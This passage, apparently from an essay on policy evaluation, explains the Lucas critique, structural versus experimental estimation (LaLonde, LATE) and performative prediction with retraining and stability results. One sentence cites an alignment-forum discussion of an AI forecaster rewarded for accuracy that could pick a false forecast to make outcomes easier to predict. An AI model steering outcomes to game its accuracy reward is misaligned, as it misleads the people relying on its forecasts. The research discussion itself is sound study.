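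The exact ratios also depend on the assumption that firms adjust fully within a year. Lucas expected a more realistic delay to lower the figure of 4.5 somewhat, but his conclusion depends only on the order of magnitude. The cost of capital, the rate of wear and the demand for the product are the same in every row, yet the response to an identical credit varies several-fold with what firms believe about the government.

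The calculation also requires an economist to know what rule firms believed the government was following. The credit that Hall and Jorgenson studied was new in 1962, so firms had no earlier episodes from which to judge *p* and *q*, and Lucas thought it might be impossible to work out what rule they had believed in. He was more hopeful about credits that are a stable and well-understood part of the tax system.

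### Inflation and output

The most consequential application was to the Phillips curve, a fitted relation between inflation and either unemployment or output. The big forecasting models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued that a permanent change in inflation would leave average unemployment unchanged. When economists tested this claim with the major models, the results from most of them contradicted it. Lucas replied that these tests were irrelevant, and built a small model to show why.

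Producers in his model sell the same good in many separate markets. Each sees the price in her own market but not the general price level. A baker might find that bread in her town sells for 2% more than she expected. If only her town's price has risen, her earnings will buy more and she should bake more, but if prices have risen by 2% everywhere, she has no reason to. She has to judge from experience which is more likely.

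Let *t* be the variance of prices across markets and *s* the variance of the general price level around what people expected. The baker's best guess is that a fraction *t*/(*s* + *t*) of any surprise is particular to her town. When the economist averages over all markets, the local differences cancel and leave

output − trend = *g* × *t*/(*s* + *t*) × (price level − expected price level)

where *g* measures how willing producers are to shift work from one period to another.

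Suppose that *g* is 2 and that *s* and *t* are both 1, so the slope is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Inflation has varied randomly around an average of 2%, and everyone expects 2%. Output is then 1% above trend in years when inflation is 3% and 1% below trend when it is 1%. An economist would find a stable trade-off in these records. A government that relied on this trade-off would expect to raise output permanently by 4% by keeping inflation at 6%. But once producers expect 6% inflation, they no longer mistake it for a rise in their own market, and output returns to trend.

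The slope can change as well. If the new policy also makes prices more erratic and raises *s* from 1 to 4, the fraction *t*/(*s* + *t*) falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A surprise of one point, which used to raise output by 1%, now raises it by 0.4%. Producers who have often mistaken general inflation for better local prices learn to ignore most price rises, so surprise inflation has less effect on output the more a government uses it.

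Economists had tried to allow for slow adjustment by including past inflation in their equations and adding up the coefficients to find the long-run effect. Lucas showed that this fails too. Suppose inflation is persistent, so that half of any rise carries over into the following year, and producers know it. The fitted equation will have a coefficient of 1 on this year's inflation and −0.5 on last year's. Adding them suggests that one more point of inflation permanently raises output by 0.5%, when the true long-run effect is zero. The 0.5 reflects how persistent inflation used to be, which a new policy might change.

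In this model, *g* and *t* serve as structural parameters. Lucas expected *g* to be fairly stable because it depends on factors such as how easily producers can store their goods, and he saw no reason for *t* to vary with policies that affect total demand. These judgements about the economy could be wrong. For example, if sellers change their prices at different times, high inflation might spread prices out and raise *t*.

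### Rules, surprises and the people who make policy

Lucas proposed that economists should estimate how a model's coefficients, θ, depend on the government's policy rule, rather than treating them as fixed. This limits which policies they can evaluate. If a government announces and explains a new rule, people can work out how it affects them, and an economist may be able to predict their response. If the government instead makes a series of unexplained decisions, people learn the pattern slowly and may at first mistake it for noise, so nobody can predict how the coefficients will change. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must explain their policies to them. He argued that economists have no way to measure the results of discretion in advance, but he did not claim that fixed rules produce better results than the discretion of able officials.

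Lucas also rejected the argument that the old equations will do for the next few quarters because expectations change slowly. A temporary surcharge on income tax, for example, reduces take-home pay but hardly changes lifetime income. People keep spending much as before, so the share of take-home pay they spend jumps at once. When the coefficients move slowly, the errors come later but still matter. Phillips curves roughly predicted the early stage of the inflation of Lucas's day, but not the worse trade-off that followed.

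Heckman observes that Lucas compared a settled state before the policy change with a settled state after it, and did not analyse the period in between. That period may matter most to a government that faces an election in two years. Heckman also says the evidence that policy changes caused the drift in real models is controversial.

The argument also applies to policymakers, which raises a deeper difficulty. If households and firms adapt their rules to their circumstances, finance ministers presumably do too. They change course because of an election, a crisis or a new economic theory, and citizens who follow politics will have seen some chance of the change and allowed for it in their earlier decisions. According to Heckman, Marschak had noticed that policy might itself depend on the economy but did not develop the point.

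Suppose firms have long expected the tax credit in about one year out of six, as in the middle row of the table. Switching it on then follows the existing rule, and an economist with records of several such episodes could use them to predict how investment will respond to the next one, without any theory of expectations. The coefficients shift only if the government changes *p* or *q*. But firms may also have expectations about how often governments make such changes. If they have allowed for every possible change, no policy is new to them, and the old relations may hold even after an apparent break with past policy.

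A structural modeller can reply that an adviser can calculate what a rule would do without explaining why a government would adopt it. An engineer can work out how a car would run with a different engine without predicting whether its owner will buy one. The reply is sound, but the adviser's calculation applies only if people believe in the new rule as much as the adviser assumes. A legally permanent tax credit will have a larger immediate effect if firms expect the next government to repeal it. The objection therefore justifies using fitted equations for the kinds of decisions people have seen many times, but not for unprecedented ones.

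Critics have found the way structural models obtain their parameters to be the weakest part of the programme. An economist can choose among models that fit the same data only by adding assumptions. Heckman explains that assumptions just sufficient to single out one model cannot be tested with those data, because a different set would fit equally well and give different parameters. Christopher Sims called the assumptions in the Cowles Commission's models "incredible" and favoured looser models that stayed closer to the data. But an economist who uses a loose model to predict the effect of an untried policy also makes an untested assumption, that the fitted relations will still hold under that policy.

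Rust raises a further doubt in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*. He agrees that economists limit themselves needlessly if they do without theory, but warns that there may be no parameters that are truly invariant to policy. If he means invariant to every conceivable policy, Haavelmo's definition already allows for this, because it treats autonomy as a matter of degree. An adviser comparing two tax credits needs machines to wear out at the same rate under both, but it does not matter if a war or a new technology would change that rate. The doubt is more serious when the parameter is a taste that the policy itself may change.

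## The case for experiments and local estimates

Since the late 1980s, many microeconomists have responded to doubts about structural parameters by measuring the effects of particular interventions instead, assuming as little as possible about how people make decisions. They prefer randomised experiments, in which a lottery decides who receives a programme. When they can't run one, they look for a natural experiment, an event outside people's control that divides them almost at random, such as a military draft lottery. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke called this change a "credibility revolution" in 2010.

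Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, separates three questions a policymaker may ask: what a policy did where a government tried it, what the same policy would do somewhere else, and what an untried policy would do. For the mayor with the buses, these might be the effects of last spring's one-week discount, a similar discount in a neighbouring city, and a kind of ticket that no city has sold. Heckman holds that the experimentalists' methods answer only the first question, while structural models address all three. Experimentalists doubt that the structural answers are reliable enough to use.

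### LaLonde's test

A 1986 study by Robert LaLonde did much to turn economists towards experiments. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes how it worked. The National Supported Work programme gave up to a year of job training to Americans with very poor prospects, including women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. A lottery excluded about half of the people in the evaluation from the training, so LaLonde could measure its effect by comparing the two groups. He then set the control group aside and checked whether standard econometric methods would give the same answer with comparison groups from two national surveys.

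The people in the surveys differed greatly from the trainees. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. LaLonde tried seven regressions that each adjusted for such differences differently. With the experimental controls, all seven gave similar results and put the gain in men's 1978 earnings at about $886. With the survey controls, the estimates varied widely, and many implied that training had greatly reduced men's earnings. Models with a second equation for who joins the programme came somewhat closer to the experimental result but still disagreed with one another. Tests of each model's fit to the data did little to distinguish the good estimates from the bad. Imbens (2009) writes in *Better LATE Than Nothing* that the study helped persuade Congress to require experimental evaluations of many federal programmes.

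Heckman and Joseph Hotz argued in 1989 that economists should first have checked whether each model matched people's earnings before the programme. They found that the models that passed came close to the experimental result. Imbens and Xu reply that such checks can rule out especially poor models but do not show how to choose among the many that fit reasonably well and rest on different assumptions.

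In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba seemed to show that the non-experimental methods could work after all. They estimated each man's probability of being in the programme from his age, schooling, past earnings and other characteristics, and compared trainees only with survey members who had similar probabilities. Their results were close to the experimental benchmark, which was $1,794 for the 185 trainees whose 1974 earnings they knew. Researchers have argued about these results ever since, and they still test new methods on the same data, as *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) does.

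When Imbens and Xu applied a range of modern methods to the 1999 data, the results depended on the survey. After they dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group, the estimates from one survey clustered around an experimental benchmark of $1,911. With the other survey, the estimates were all negative, although the experiment showed a gain of $306. Neither that gain nor its difference from the estimates was statistically significant. Most estimates for LaLonde's original sample of men were also negative. Even where a method got the average right, it could be badly wrong about particular kinds of trainee. Before anyone was dropped, one method's estimates for individual trainees ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, compared with a range of −$236 to $3,817 estimated from the experimental data.

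Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, estimating the training's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training took place. Every method that relied on the surveys found a large negative effect, so the trainees already differed from apparently similar people before the programme began. Adjusting for 1975 earnings might remove the difference, but the test doesn't show that it does, and the accurate estimates of 1999 may have been partly luck. A study of Massachusetts lottery players, with six years of earnings from before each win, easily passed the same kind of test. Non-experimental estimates can be credible, but economists with no experiment for comparison need this kind of evidence before relying on them.

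### What randomisation provides

Imbens argues that a researcher who controls who receives a treatment has little to gain and much to lose by letting people choose for themselves. Randomisation also lets the researcher test, without a theory of behaviour, whether the treatment had any effect, as the statistician Ronald Fisher showed in the 1920s. Suppose a lottery picks four of eight jobseekers for training, and those four find work while the other four do not. If training made no difference to anyone, the same four people would have found work whoever had won the lottery. There are 70 ways to pick four people out of eight, and only one picks exactly those four, so the probability of this result by luck alone is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%.

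To estimate the average effect, the researcher must also assume that one person's training does not affect anyone else. If the town had only four vacancies, the training might have decided who got the jobs without creating any. Expanding the programme to the whole town would then achieve nothing. Heckman complains that researchers who use experiments assume such interactions away, although they are central to many economic questions.

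Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, accepts that under ideal conditions a randomised trial gives a convincing estimate of a project's average effect. But he denies that trials deserve special rank as evidence, and adds that practical problems often spoil them. Imbens, replying to an earlier version of the essay, places experiments at the top of the hierarchy of evidence. He points out that practical problems such as missing data affect other studies too, and that his opponents name no case in which researchers would have learned more by giving up control of who received the treatment. This reply is persuasive on the first of Heckman's questions, but Deaton's better objections concern how the answer is used.

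### Whose effect an instrument measures

Many natural experiments make people more likely to receive a treatment but don't determine who receives it. Angrist used the Vietnam-era draft lottery to study how military service affected men's later earnings. Simply comparing veterans with other men would be misleading, because men who volunteer differ from men who do not. The lottery made some men eligible for the draft at random, but some eligible men never served and some ineligible men volunteered. Economists call the lottery an instrument, which means that it changes who receives a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment.

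With made-up figures, suppose that 35% of eligible men and 20% of ineligible men serve, and that eligible men later earn $300 a year less on average. If the lottery affects earnings only through service, the whole difference comes from the 15% of men who served because of their number. Their average loss is

300 / (0.35 − 0.20) = $2,000

Guido Imbens and Angrist set out the conditions for this calculation in 1994 and named the result the local average treatment effect, or LATE. The compliers are the 15% of men whose lottery number determined whether they served. Another 20% would serve and 65% would not, whatever their number.

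The calculation rests on three assumptions. The first is that the lottery was random, which it was. The second is that a man's number can affect his earnings only through military service. This would be false if men with low numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft and earned more as a result. The third is that no man would volunteer if not drafted but refuse to serve if drafted.

The $2,000 is the right figure for a government that wants to compensate the men it conscripted. A government planning a universal draft also needs to know about the men who would never have served under the old draft, and the records include no such men who served. Studies that compare cases on either side of a cut-off have a similar limit. A researcher who compares districts that a party barely won with districts it barely lost can measure the advantage of incumbency in close races but not in safe seats.

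Deaton criticizes the LATE with an imaginary study of whether railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. The analyst's instrument is the government's designation of some cities as infrastructure zones. Her estimate is the average effect in cities that built a station because of the designation, a group that may be of no interest to the government or the World Bank. Stations may reduce poverty in some cities but not others, and Deaton thinks the main subject of study should be why. He objects that the analyst let her instrument determine her question, when she should have chosen the question first.

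Imbens answers that he focuses on compliers because the data support a credible estimate for them, not because he considers them the only or even the main group of interest. Researchers may also estimate the effect for everyone, but he wants them to report that figure separately because it requires additional and often less credible assumptions.

He also argues that the local estimate can matter when the data give little information about the whole population. In a hypothetical drug trial, half the patients refuse the drug. In one version, the drug lowers survival by 25 percentage points among those who take it, and 25% of the refusers survive. In the other, it raises survival by 25 points among those who take it, and 75% of the refusers survive. Nobody knows how the refusers would have fared on the drug. In both versions, the average effect on all patients could therefore be anything from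 −25 to +25 points, and a doctor who knew only this range could not distinguish the two drugs.

### From one group to another

Heckman offers a way to work out which other policies a local estimate can inform. He builds on Edward Vytlacil's 2002 proof that the LATE assumptions are equivalent to a simple model of choice, in which people take part if the programme's appeal exceeds their reluctance. The experimentalists' method therefore relies on some theory of behaviour, even if they don't state it. Imbens likewise rejects the charge that researchers who use instruments do without theory, since only knowledge of the subject can justify the claim that an instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment.

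Suppose an economist ranks everyone by their reluctance to take job training, from 0 for the most eager person to 1 for the most reluctant. The marginal treatment effect is the average gain among people at a given rank *u*. If the most eager people also gain the most, the gain in yearly earnings might be $4,000 × (1 − *u*). The average gain for any group then depends on which ranks it includes.

| Group | Ranks | Average gain |
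|---|---|---|
| Already taking part | 0 to 0.2 | $3,600 |
| Drawn in by a small stipend | 0.2 to 0.4 | $2,800 |
| Drawn in by a larger stipend | 0.4 to 0.7 | $1,800 |
| Everyone | 0 to 1 | $2,000 |

A study of the small stipend would correctly find a gain of $2,800. If each additional place costs $2,400, that stipend is worthwhile, but the larger one is not. A government that assumed the same $2,800 gain for both would pay for too many places. The study would provide no evidence about the people at ranks 0.4 to 0.7, because they would not join for the small stipend.

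However, the same estimate can help with a policy nobody has tried. If a new bus line to the training centre would also raise participation from 20% to 40%, the people it attracts should gain $2,800 on average. For policies that work only by changing who takes part, Heckman regards this as an answer to his third question. Using the estimate this way requires the ranking to be the same for both policies. But a stipend may appeal most to people who are short of money and a bus line to people without cars, and these groups may not benefit equally from training.

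Angrist and Fernandez-Val (2010), in *ExtrapoLATE-ing*, stay closer to the experimentalists' methods. They assume that instruments produce different estimates only because their compliers differ in observable characteristics. The researcher can then estimate the effect separately for each group with the same characteristics and reweight the results to match a new population. They illustrate this by using twin births and the sexes of a family's children as instruments to estimate how having children affects parents' work.

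Imbens takes a more informal approach to new settings. He considers a Californian official who wants to know whether making classes 10% smaller would raise test scores. An experiment in Tennessee gives the most credible estimate, followed by a natural experiment in Israel. A study in Connecticut is less credible, but its setting is more like California's. He thinks the official should learn something from each study, and more from all three together than from any one.

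Structural modellers can go further by making assumptions about how people weigh one consideration against another. Heckman gives the example of students who go to college if the expected increase in their earnings exceeds the cost. An economist who knows how enrolment responds to a $1,000 cut in tuition can then predict the response to a $1,000 rise in expected earnings, even if those earnings have never varied. Like Marschak's forecast for an untried tax, this prediction assumes that people respond in the same way to equal sums from different sources. It would fail if, say, students gave more weight to bills due now than to wages ten years away.

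### Sufficient statistics

Some economists take a middle way. They use theory to derive a formula for the effect they want, then estimate only the few quantities that appear in it. These are called sufficient statistics because the formula requires nothing else from the data. Heckman, who notes that Raj Chetty surveyed a large literature on this approach in 2009, supports the general idea and traces it to Marschak.

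The welfare loss from a tax is a standard example. When a tax raises the price of a good, some people stop buying it even though they value it at more than it costs to produce. The loss is the harm to buyers minus the revenue that the government collects. If sellers will supply any amount at a fixed price and demand is a straight line, then

welfare loss = ½ × tax² × slope

where the slope is the fall in sales for each unit increase in price. The economist needs no model of why people buy the good. A small experiment that varies the price can measure the slope.

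Suppose the untaxed price is 1 and demand is 100/price. Sales are then 100 and the slope at that price is also 100. Because this demand curve is not a straight line, the true loss from a tax *t* is

100 ln(1 + *t*) − 100*t*/(1 + *t*)

The first term is the harm to buyers and the second is the revenue.

| Tax | Sales, by the straight line | Actual sales | Loss, by the formula | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
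| 0.1 | 90 | 90.9 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 66.7 | 12.5 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 19.3 |

The formula works fairly well for a tax of 0.1 but overstates the loss from a tax of 1 by a factor of about 2.6. A straight line with a slope of 100 implies that buyers would stop buying the good when its price doubles, so that the larger tax would raise nothing, when it would actually raise 50.

A larger experiment near the untaxed price would not correct the mistake, just as more records at a fare of 2 would not help the mayor. At a price of 1, the straight line 200 − 100 × price gives the same sales and slope as the curve 100/price. If the line were the true demand curve, the loss of 50 would be right. Under the curve, people always spend 100 on the good, and an economist who knew that could calculate the loss from any tax.

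The slope changes with the policy, and at a price of 2 it is only 25. A researcher who measured it there could very accurately predict the loss from a further small increase. Raising the tax from 1 to 1.1 adds about 1 × 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 to the loss, which matches the true figure to two decimal places. The method therefore suits governments that adjust a policy in small steps and measure again after each one, but it predicts the effects of a large reform poorly.

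### Experiments inside structural models

Both sides have conceded a good deal. Imbens acknowledges that experiments can rarely settle questions about macroeconomic policy and cannot settle questions about mergers or economy-wide effects. He worries that researchers who prefer randomisation may avoid such questions, and points out that scientists concluded without a direct experiment that smoking causes lung cancer. He also thinks findings in economics are harder to apply in other places than findings in medicine. A vaccine that works in America will probably work against the same strain in Africa, but a school reform that succeeds in England may fail in America.

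Heckman admits that full structural models are often harder to compute, replicate and check than the experimentalists' estimates, and that some of the early ones gave absurd results. In 1999 he called the empirical record of the structural approach "at best, mixed", because economic data had yielded few stable parameters. But he also complained that natural experiments produce isolated findings that are hard to combine because researchers seldom connect them through a common theory. Deaton welcomes experiments that test why something works, and says that the best experimentalists in development economics already run them.

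These concessions leave room for using both methods together, as Imbens shows with the example of a price cap on a good. Suppose that raising the cap by 1 changes each household's demand by −10 + 0.1 × income, with income in thousands. Average income is 40 in Tennessee and 60 in California, so the true average effects are −6 and −4. Policymakers in California want to forecast the effect there. They have an experiment from Tennessee and a structural model fitted to ordinary sales records from Connecticut. The model has the right coefficient on income, but a flaw in the data makes its constant −7 instead of −10.

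| Source of the forecast | Tennessee | California |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −6 | −4 |
| Tennessee experiment, applied unchanged | −6 | −6 |
| Connecticut model | −3 | −1 |
| Connecticut model, adjusted to fit the experiment | −6 | −4 |

The experimental result is correct for Tennessee but doesn't account for the difference in income. The model does, but its starting value of −7 is wrong. Comparing the model's forecast for Tennessee with the experimental result reveals the error, and changing the −7 back to −10 makes the forecast for California correct.

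Economists have worked this way for decades. Imbens cites a 1979 study by Jerry Hausman and David Wise that used a randomised trial of income support to estimate a model of why participants drop out of such trials. Later researchers used the random winnings of lottery players to build models of work, and timber auctions with randomly chosen formats to build models of bidding. In each case, randomisation supplies variation unrelated to people's own choices, and the model lets researchers reason about conditions outside the experiment.

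But one experiment cannot check every part of a model. If the income coefficient in the Connecticut model had been 0.2, an economist could still have made the model fit Tennessee by changing its constant to −14, but its forecast for California would have been −2. A second experiment would expose the mistake if it were run in a much richer or poorer state, but not in one with the same average income. This is why Imbens recommends running experiments in settings that differ as widely as possible.

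## The case for modelling the response to the prediction

Experimentalists and structural modellers study what happens when someone changes a price, a tax or a programme, but publishing a forecast can also change people's behaviour. A warning that a bank is about to fail is self-fulfilling if it starts the run that ruins the bank. A forecast of heavy traffic on a road is self-defeating if enough drivers avoid the road to keep it clear. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts. Others hold that a forecaster can still succeed by modelling how people respond to the forecast, or by refitting the model until its forecasts match the outcomes they help to produce.

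### When a published forecast can be correct

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, gave the classic reply to this pessimism. Let *P* be the forecast that an economist publishes and *R*(*P*) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if

*P* = *R*(*P*)

They proved that such a forecast exists if *R* is bounded and continuous, as Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. These conditions mean that outcomes stay within limits and that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Herbert Simon used the same theorem in the same year to study election polls.

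Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll. For every point above 50% that a poll gives her, she loses half a point, because some supporters decide she doesn't need their votes. If a pollster publishes 60%, he will be wrong, because she will win only 55%. If he publishes 56.7%, she will win 56.7%. A matching number must exist if the result changes smoothly with the poll. After a poll of 0% her result can't be lower than the poll, and after a poll of 100% it can't be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

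To find that number, the pollster has to know *R*, and Palacio-Vera points out that this includes how far people will believe the forecast. If voters reacted half as strongly, the correct poll would be 58%. The pollster may not even know the direction of the response. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that voters may move towards the leading party or the trailing one, and that researchers disagree about the strength of both effects. There may also be no correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even otherwise well-behaved model economies can lack one, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

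### Retraining until the forecast settles

A forecaster who doesn't know *R* can publish a forecast, see what happens and fit the model again. Machine-learning engineers routinely do this and call it retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the practice a mathematical theory. Statisticians usually assume that their data come from one fixed distribution of characteristics and outcomes. The paper lets the distribution, *D*(θ), depend on θ, the parameters of the model in use. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge him more interest, which makes default more likely. Customers may also alter their finances to get a better score, which changes the characteristics the model relies on. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) discusses this problem.

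A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use leaves it unchanged. Suppose an employment office forecasts how many weeks a group of jobseekers will need to find work. Its caseworkers think training is wasted on people with poor prospects, so they offer the group fewer places the longer the forecast. The result is

average weeks to find work = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

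Before the office made any forecasts, everyone in the group got training and took 10 weeks on average, so the first forecast is 10. The caseworkers react to it, and the average rises to 15. The retrained model forecasts 15, and the average rises to 17.5. Each retraining halves the forecast's remaining distance to 20, where it is exactly right.

More generally, if the outcome is *a* + *b* × forecast, the only correct forecast is *a*/(1 − *b*), and each retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from that value by *b*. In the table, *a* is always 10.

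| Response, *b* | Successive forecasts | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | 6.7 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | none |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | none above zero |

A negative *b* means that caseworkers give more training to groups with longer forecasts. When *b* is −1, a correct forecast exists, but with each retraining the forecast jumps from one side of it to the other and never reaches it. When *b* is 1 or more, the forecasts keep rising. In a real office they would stop once the caseworkers had no more training places to take away, and the forecast would then be correct, but with the worst possible outcome.

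Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It uses three quantities: ε limits how far the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters, β limits how quickly the slope of the error function can change, and γ measures how sharply the error rises around its minimum. Each retraining then changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the one before, so retraining converges if

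ε < γ/β

In the employment example β and γ are equal, so the condition holds when the response is smaller than 1. Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise, the forecast alternates between 1 and 0.

The office doesn't have to wait for the forecasts to converge. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two retrainings are enough to calculate a constant response. From the forecasts 10, 15 and 17.5, the office can work out *b* as the ratio of successive changes, 2.5/5 = 0.5, and *a* as 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10. It can then forecast 20 immediately. This works even where retraining never settles. For example, the forecasts 10, 0 and 10 give a *b* of −1 and a correct forecast of 5.

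Hardt also shows that a penalty on large forecasts can make retraining converge when the response is strong. Suppose *b* is 1.5 and the penalty halves each new forecast. The forecasts settle at 20, but the outcome is then 40. A group with an *a* of 6 instead of 10 would settle at a forecast of 12, so the forecasts still rank the two groups correctly. A correct ranking may be enough for a video platform deciding which clips to show first, but not for an office planning its budget. The ranking can also be wrong if the groups have different values of *b*.

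The same arithmetic applies to a language model trained partly on its own output. If 90% of each new training set comes from the previous model and 10% is fresh human writing, Hardt's result implies that the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by a tenth each round. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so it doesn't rule out the deterioration that other researchers have reported.

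These results apply if people respond in a regular way. Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation with real credit records, but they supplied the formula for how applicants would react. The simulation could therefore test how well retraining works under an assumed response, but not whether real borrowers respond that way.

### A stable forecast need not be the most accurate

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that would result from its own use. With numbers added, their example of a biased coin shows how this differs from stability. Suppose the chance of heads is

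0.7 + 0.25 × (forecast − 0.5)

The stable forecast is 0.767, because it produces a 0.767 chance of heads. A forecast of 0.9 produces only a 0.8 chance of heads, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.170 against 0.179. The false forecast has the lower error because it makes the outcome more certain, and a more certain outcome is easier to predict. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on an AI alignment forum, makes the same point about an AI forecaster rewarded for accuracy.

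Perdomo's 2025 paper proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, both overall and within chosen groups. The proof does not require outcomes to change smoothly with the forecast, so it covers a school that gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted score falls below a cut-off. Sometimes the forecaster must choose at random between forecasts. Suppose the true chance of an event is always one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one percentage point lower otherwise. No single forecast is correct, but choosing with equal probability between 50% and a slightly higher figure is correct on average.

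This strategy has an expected squared error of 0.25, the worst available. A forecast of 0% would be off by one percentage point but have an expected squared error of only 0.01. Matching the average outcome is therefore a weak test of a forecast that can influence the outcome.

### When a correct forecast does harm

The employment office's forecast of 20 weeks passes every test of fit, so nobody has a reason to retrain the model. But the same people needed 10 weeks before the office began forecasting, and the forecast is correct because caseworkers denied training to people with long forecasts. Retraining can also reverse the order of two groups. A group that would find work in 6 weeks with full access to training, but for which *b* is 0.8, ends up with a correct forecast of 30 weeks, which is longer than the first group's 20.

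Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025), make this objection with an example based on a recent case in Austria. Some policymakers want to reserve the best courses for jobseekers at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, believing that people at high risk will not benefit. In an earlier analysis of Swiss administrative data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective courses, although they stood to gain the most. They estimate that giving these workers priority would narrow the gap between men's and women's job prospects without increasing long-term unemployment overall. Their evidence comes from records of past decisions rather than a trial of that policy.

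A self-defeating forecast can do harm too, but it is easier to detect. Zezulka and Genin describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which was why so many survived. If a hospital used the forecasts to decide whom to send home, more asthmatics would die, and the doctors would see that the model was wrong. A modeller who cared only about accuracy could fix the error by predicting a moderate risk for asthmatics, so that they received a moderate level of care and died at the predicted rate. The forecasts would be correct again, but the patients would be worse off than under intensive care.

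Financial markets provide a well-known case of a model that became more accurate because people used it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites MacKenzie and Millo's 2003 finding that a standard formula for pricing options "made itself true" by shaping what traders did. The paper argues that institutions should keep engaging with the effects of their models instead of looking for an equilibrium.

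### Choosing forecasts for their effects

One reply is to optimise the outcome directly. Perdomo notes that a forecaster can replace the usual measure of error with one that rewards desirable outcomes. The employment office would then announce a forecast of zero weeks, and people would find work in 10 weeks.

That forecast would be false, and the caseworkers would eventually notice. Zezulka and Genin imagine a city where caseworkers favour people at moderate risk, and modellers try to exploit this by lowering women's risk scores. More women get training at first. Then the caseworkers begin to suspect that the scores are too low and change their response, reserving places for people with low scores, who are more often men.

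Someone also has to decide which outcomes are desirable, and that person may not have the public's interests in mind. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that firms whose predictions strongly influence people can steer them towards outcomes more profitable for the firms. Even a well-meaning office can't use forecasts designed to achieve one goal to settle an argument about what its goal should be. An algorithm that openly recommends who should get training avoids the deception but can't settle that argument either.

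### Measuring the response

Another reply is to estimate the response by experiment. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes using interventions to test whether predictions change outcomes. The employment office might randomly divide a set of similar groups into two halves, then show its caseworkers a forecast of 12 weeks for one half and 16 weeks for the other. If *b* is 0.5, the groups will take 16 and 18 weeks, and the office can find *b* by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in forecasts. But the groups with the longer forecast spend two more weeks out of work because of the test. Caseworkers who know that the forecasts are random may also pay less attention to them.

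Zezulka and Genin prefer to forecast what would happen under each decision. Suppose jobseekers take 10 weeks to find work with training and 30 weeks without it. The single forecast of 20 weeks is correct only because half of them don't get training. Publishing both figures would show caseworkers how much training shortens the search, and both would stay correct however the caseworkers allocated the places, provided one person's training did not affect another's chances. But the office would have to estimate the effect of training, which is much harder than forecasting an average, especially without an experiment.

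### Why the response has to be stable

Perdomo says that the problem of forecasts that affect outcomes is central to the Lucas critique. Lucas wanted to derive people's new decision rules from their tastes and technology. A forecaster who retrains a model can measure how people respond without explaining why. The employment office doesn't need a theory of how its caseworkers behave, which is a considerable advantage if any such theory would be unreliable.

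But the relation between forecast and outcome is then a reduced-form relation, and the method requires it to be invariant however the office changes its model. Perdomo and colleagues explicitly assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. A new training budget or a new instruction to caseworkers could violate that assumption.

Suppose *b* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after the office's first forecast, so that the first three forecasts are 10, 15 and 19. Hardt's two-step calculation would then estimate *b* as 0.8 and give a forecast of 35, but the correct forecast is now 25. Ordinary retraining would move towards 25 if *b* stayed at 0.6. Hardt proves that the influence of retraining's starting point gradually disappears even if the response keeps changing, as long as the size of the response stays below a fixed limit smaller than 1. But the forecasts may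 never settle, and each one relies on the response to the previous model. The economic forecasters whom Lucas criticised had the same problem when they kept re-estimating their equations.

A modeller can try to include changes in how people respond to predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes work in which people lose trust after inaccurate predictions, and retraining still converges if their sensitivity is suitably limited. That model allows the response to change but assumes a stable rule for how trust changes. A bank that rescores its applicants every month can at least check this kind of assumption each time and refit the model when the assumption fails.

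## The case that tastes themselves respond to policy

Lucas expected people to change their decision rules when policy changed, but he assumed their tastes stayed fixed, as most structural modellers do. If a policy can change what people like or feel obliged to do, the supposedly structural parameters may change too.

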